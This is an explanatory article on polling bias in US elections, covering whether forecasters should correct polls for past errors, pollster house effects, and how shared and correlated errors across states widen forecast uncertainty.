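The polls have understated support for the Republican in each of the last three presidential elections. If errors were equally likely to favor either party, three elections would have a 25% chance of all erring in the same direction, so the run alone is weak evidence of a lasting bias. But according to Pasek and colleagues, polls for all offices were 4.6 points too Democratic in 2020 and 0.6 points too Republican in the 2022 midterms. A forecaster who adjusted the 2022 polls for the 2020 bias would have increased the error to 5.2 points. The bias may be limited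 to elections with Trump on the ballot, and the task force says it is unclear whether it will persist without him.

Pollsters also try to fix their mistakes. AAPOR says that weighting by education became much more common after its review of the 2016 polls. If such a change works, a forecaster who also subtracts the old bias corrects the same error twice. Weighting by education evidently wasn't enough, since the 2020 polls had a larger bias in the same direction. Panagopoulos found that 14 final national polls gave Joe Biden an average lead of 7.6 points, while he won by 4.5, and that 117 of 136 state polls leaned Democratic.

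### The records of individual pollsters

A pollster's own bias can also change from one election to the next. In the battleground states, Rasmussen and ARG leaned Democratic in 2004 but were the most Republican-leaning public pollsters in 2012. A forecaster who shifted the two firms' 2012 polls toward the Republicans to correct for their 2004 bias would have made those polls even less accurate.

A firm can appear unbiased over several elections without having been accurate in any one of them. Yost lists 12 final Rasmussen polls of Pennsylvania from 2008 to 2020, whose errors average less than 0.1 points, closer to zero than any other firm's on the list. Rasmussen's Republican lean made its polls less accurate in 2012, but in 2016 and 2020 a lean in that direction offset part of the industry's Democratic bias.

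The same thing happens with whole groups of pollsters. In 2020, according to Panagopoulos, Republican organisations produced the only group of state polls without a Democratic lean. Republican firms were again slightly more accurate than others in 2024, but Pasek and colleagues didn't find this in 2022, when the average poll had no Democratic lean. Automated phone polls of the states were the most accurate type in 2008 and the least accurate in 2012. A forecaster who favours whichever group did best last time is partly assuming that the industry will err in the same direction again.

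Forecasters usually use pollster ratings to decide how much weight to give a poll, which is safer than subtracting the pollster's estimated bias from its results. The 2015 battleground study suggests giving less weight to pollsters with significant past bias, but notes that this assumes the bias will continue. It also cites Nate Silver's 2014 conclusion that pollster ratings made little practical difference to predictions. Evidence from 2024 also suggests that ratings may help little. Firms that published many polls had somewhat smaller errors, but the firms with the longest histories did slightly worse than those that had been polling for only one or two elections.

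### The case for correction

Some regularities in polls are more dependable than the direction of the final error. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, corrected the 2008 polls for two of them. Early leads tend to shrink, and the party in the White House tends to do better on election day than in late-summer polls. Earlier work by the political scientist James Campbell found both patterns in national polls from early September between 1952 and 1996. The relationship is roughly

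vote = 50 + 0.55 × (poll − 47)

where both figures are the incumbent party's percentage. A candidate at 47% in September could expect to win 50% of the vote, and one at 60% could expect only about 57%.

Rothschild used earlier elections to fit a separate line of this kind for each day of the campaign, then applied the lines to 74 presidential and Senate races in 2008. The method also estimates the spread of past errors around each line and uses it to convert the projected vote into a probability of winning. Corrected polls gave useful forecasts, but prices from the betting market Intrade, also corrected, did better early in the campaign. Intrade tended to underprice favourites, so a price of 85 cents on the dollar implied a probability of about 95%.

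This supports correcting polls taken months before an election, but it is much weaker evidence for correcting final polls. By election eve in 2008, two leading polling averages had Obama ahead by 7.9 points of the two-party vote, and he won by 7.4, so there was little left to correct. The comparison also didn't include the same polls without the correction, so it doesn't measure how much the correction added.

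The correction was fitted to 2000 and 2004, so it also couldn't account for what was different about 2008. Rothschild found that all the forecasts that year were too favourable to the incumbent party, the Republicans. When the corrected polls gave a Republican an even chance, the probability that best fitted the results was about 22%. The forecasts covered the last 130 days, so part of that gap reflects voters who changed their minds during the financial crisis rather than polling error.

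A more recent attempt goes directly after bias in who responds. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 adults. The method starts from an exact formula for the error in a candidate's share:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *s*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between supporting the candidate and being in the sample, *f* is the fraction of voters in the sample, and *s* is the standard deviation of support, about 0.5 in a close race. The survey had 2,503 respondents in Pennsylvania, where about 7.03 million people voted, so the square root is 53. With the correlation of −0.0045 reported for Trump supporters in 2016, the error is

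−0.0045 × 53 × 0.5 = −0.119

or nearly 12 points too low for Trump. A correlation that looks negligible does this much damage because the sample is such a small part of the electorate.

Subtracting the error implied by the 2016 correlation reduced the typical error in Trump's state shares in 2024 from 13 points to 5. This worked because the correlation had hardly changed by 2024, when it was −0.0044 among all the survey's respondents, but Chooi warns that it may shift in future elections. The 13-point error comes from the survey's unweighted answers, which include people who didn't vote. Published state polls that year missed Trump's share by only about 2.5 points on average, so they were already free of most of the bias that this method removes.

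Pollsters can make a similar correction within the poll by weighting respondents on how they voted in the last election. When Pasek and colleagues reweighted raw data from 2024, the average Democratic lean was 5.5 points with demographic weights alone and 3.4 points when they added the 2020 vote, though some samples lacked that information. This method uses data about current respondents instead of assuming that an old error will recur. It can still go wrong if people misremember their vote or if many new voters turn out, as they did in 2024.

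House effects are also worth correcting, because a forecaster can estimate them during the campaign. In the last week of the 2012 race, Votamatic had Florida tied. Rasmussen, Gravis Marketing and ARG, which leaned toward Romney by about 1.5 points of share, had conducted 20% of the state's polls. Removing them would have raised Obama's average by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points of share, or 0.6 points of margin. He won Florida by 0.9 points. Correcting for house effects stops the average from moving just because the mix of firms has changed. It can't correct a bias that all the firms share, and in 2020 removing the most Republican-leaning pollsters would have made the average less accurate.

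### Widening the uncertainty

A forecaster who can't predict the direction of the shared error can still allow for its size. Suppose ten polls of a state put a candidate at 51% of the two-party vote on average, and each poll has a random error with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The average then has a standard error of

2.2/√10 = 0.70 points

The candidate is 1 point above the 50% needed to win, or 1.44 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and the forecaster has no other information about the race, the chance of winning is about 92%.

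Now add a shared error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which matches the average absolute bias of 1.2 points in state presidential races. The total becomes

√(0.70² + 1.5²) = 1.65 points

The estimate is still 51%, but that is only 0.60 standard errors above 50%, so the candidate's chance of winning falls to about 73%.

| Polls averaging 51% | Chance of winning, no shared error | Chance of winning, with shared error |
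|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 65% |
| 10 | 92% | 73% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 75% |

Shared error makes little difference to a forecast based on one poll, because random error dominates. If 100 polls put a candidate at 51%, a forecaster who ignores shared error would be nearly certain that the candidate will win, while one who accounts for it would give the candidate three chances in four. No number of additional polls at 51% could raise that probability above 75%.

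The standard deviation of the shared bias is hard to choose because nobody can estimate the bias of a particular race beforehand. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues therefore suggest using historical averages and building them into published margins of error. But those averages may understate future bias. Bon and colleagues' figure for 2016, an average shared error of 2.6 points, implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, which gives the candidate at 51% in ten polls only a 62% chance of winning.

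The three elections from 2004 to 2012 provide little evidence for this choice. The average state-poll errors in the table above were −1.1, −0.2 and +1.9 points of margin. Their mean is +0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so they don't justify shifting a forecast in either direction. Their standard deviation is 1.5 points, but three observations are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.8 to almost 10. A forecaster who took 1.5 as exact would have considered the 2016 state error rare and the 2020 error even rarer.

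Forecasters can also be too cautious. In 2008, according to Rothschild, candidates to whom FiveThirtyEight gave an 80–90% chance of winning lost only 7% of the time, when about 15% should have lost. But that isn't strong evidence that the site's probabilities were wrong, because polling errors are partly shared across states. If the shared error happens to be small one year, favourites will win nearly everywhere, and a forecaster who made the right allowance for error will look too cautious. Fifty state forecasts in one election therefore provide much less evidence than fifty independent forecasts would. By contrast, Votamatic describes Drew Linzer's 2008 model as "a bit overconfident", and for 2012 Linzer was prepared to accept 90% intervals that contained the result only 80% of the time.

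### When the states err together

Shared error matters even more for the Electoral College, because the error in one state tends to resemble the error in others. If state errors were independent, a candidate who fell short of the polls in Michigan would probably do better against them in Arizona, but a small error shared across states can decide the election.

Two weeks before the 2012 election, Votamatic had three states tied and calculated that Obama would win by 281 electoral votes to 257 even if Romney took all three. To win, Romney needed to gain another 1 or 2 points across the states. If the shared error was the same in every state and had a standard deviation of 1.5 points of share, the chance that the polls understated Romney's support by that much was between 9% and 25%, even if no voter changed their mind. Silver's model, which gave Romney up to a 30% chance at about that time,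 was closer to this range than forecasts that treated the result as nearly certain.

In 2024 the polls were so close that either candidate could easily have won, and correlation determined how lopsided the result would be. Seven battleground states together had 93 electoral votes. The table treats all seven as exactly tied, so each candidate wins half of those votes on average.

| Errors in the seven states | Chance that one candidate wins all seven | Standard deviation of a candidate's electoral votes |
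|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% | 18 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 25% | 31 |
| Identical | 100% | 47 |

If polling errors in seven tied states are independent, one candidate or the other sweeps all seven one time in 64. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between the errors, a sweep happens one time in four. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of electoral votes, but it makes extreme results much more likely.

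In 2024, the polling averages that Pasek and colleagues report had Trump ahead in Arizona, Georgia, Nevada and North Carolina, Harris ahead in Michigan and Wisconsin, and Pennsylvania tied. Taken literally, they gave Trump 268 electoral votes and Harris 251, with Pennsylvania's 19 deciding the presidency. But the averages overstated Harris in all seven states, by 0.6 to 3.3 points, and Trump won them all, finishing with 312 electoral votes. If each state's error had been the same size in the other direction, Harris would have won all of them except Georgia and finished with 303.

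Pasek and colleagues found that state presidential polls in 2024 had their smallest average error since 1944. Baltas and Giakoumaki (2025) studied 100 national and battleground polls in *An Analysis of Polling Performance in the 2024 US Presidential Election* and concluded that systematic bias still compromises their accuracy. Both findings can be right, because errors can be small by historical standards and still almost all run in the same direction.

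Correlation between states' polling errors matters most to a candidate who is behind. Suppose the candidate must win three states and has a 25% chance in each. If the errors are independent, the chance of winning all three is 1.6%. It rises to about 7% with a correlation of 0.5, and to 25% if the errors are identical. The day before the 2016 election, the New York Times gave Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Trump then beat the forecasts by about 2 points nationally and carried Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues use this election to illustrate how even modest errors shared across states can greatly change the chance of winning.

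### How forecasting models treat polling error

The models of 2008 and 2012 already differed on this point. According to Rothschild, FiveThirtyEight ran 10,000 simulated elections in 2008, with sampling error, movement in individual states and national movement that shifted the states together. Linzer's 2012 model also let opinion in the states move together, but assumed that the pollsters' biases cancelled out. The 2015 pooling model had no term for shared polling error.

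Later models usually give that error its own term. *The Economist*'s 2020 model is an influential example, and its code is public. *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) applies a model of this type to the 2016 polls. The model has terms for changes over time, correlation between states and several kinds of polling bias, including differences in accuracy between states and leftover differences between polls. The paper finds that two of the model's components together explain most of its remaining uncertainty.

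Such a model needs an assumption about the shared error before the votes come in. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) tests the effect of changing that assumption. The standard version expects the polls to be unbiased on average but allows for error in either direction. The researchers moved the expected bias away from zero by three quarters of its standard deviation, then reran the 2016 forecast as of 14 days before the election.

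The results show why forecasters can't simply rely on a model to detect polling bias. If all the polls are biased in the same direction and the model doesn't allow for that, combining them with other information, such as the fundamentals (typically measures like economic growth and the president's popularity), may adjust the wrong part of the forecast. How much each part changes depends on the forecaster's assumptions. Running the forecast under several assumed biases at least shows how sensitive the conclusion is to the bias.

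Past errors can guide forecasters' assumptions about polling bias, but they don't determine its direction in the next election. *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) found that pollster bias changes in direction and size between elections and follows different patterns in Republican, Democratic and closely divided states. The researchers tested their 2024 predictions against a range of possible biases instead of subtracting a single figure. They took the range from 2016 errors in politically similar states and treated every value in it as equally likely. This is more cautious than a fixed correction, but if all the errors in a group of states fell on one side in 2016, the range will be skewed that way too.

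Forecasters for the 2026 midterm elections also relied on simulation. The Argument's *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model* describes simulated elections with correlated errors at the demographic, state and national levels. If polls overstate one party's support among Hispanic voters, for example, the error will be largest where many Hispanic voters live. FiftyPlusOne, another forecasting site, combined separate models of the polls, the fundamentals and the ratings of professional race-watchers. The site weighted each model by the size of its errors in past elections, then used the combined model's own past errors to set the uncertainty. This method has the advantage of measuring the error of the whole forecast, whatever its cause.

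Forecasters' estimates of polling error still depend on which past elections they use. According to Silver Bulletin's *flipr midterms model methodology*, Silver's current model for Congress and governors estimates polling error from both midterm and presidential years. That gives it more elections to use, but polling bias has recently differed between the two. The average bias across all offices was less than 1 point in the midterms of 2018 and 2022, and between 2.7 and 4.6 points in the presidential years of 2016, 2020 and 2024.
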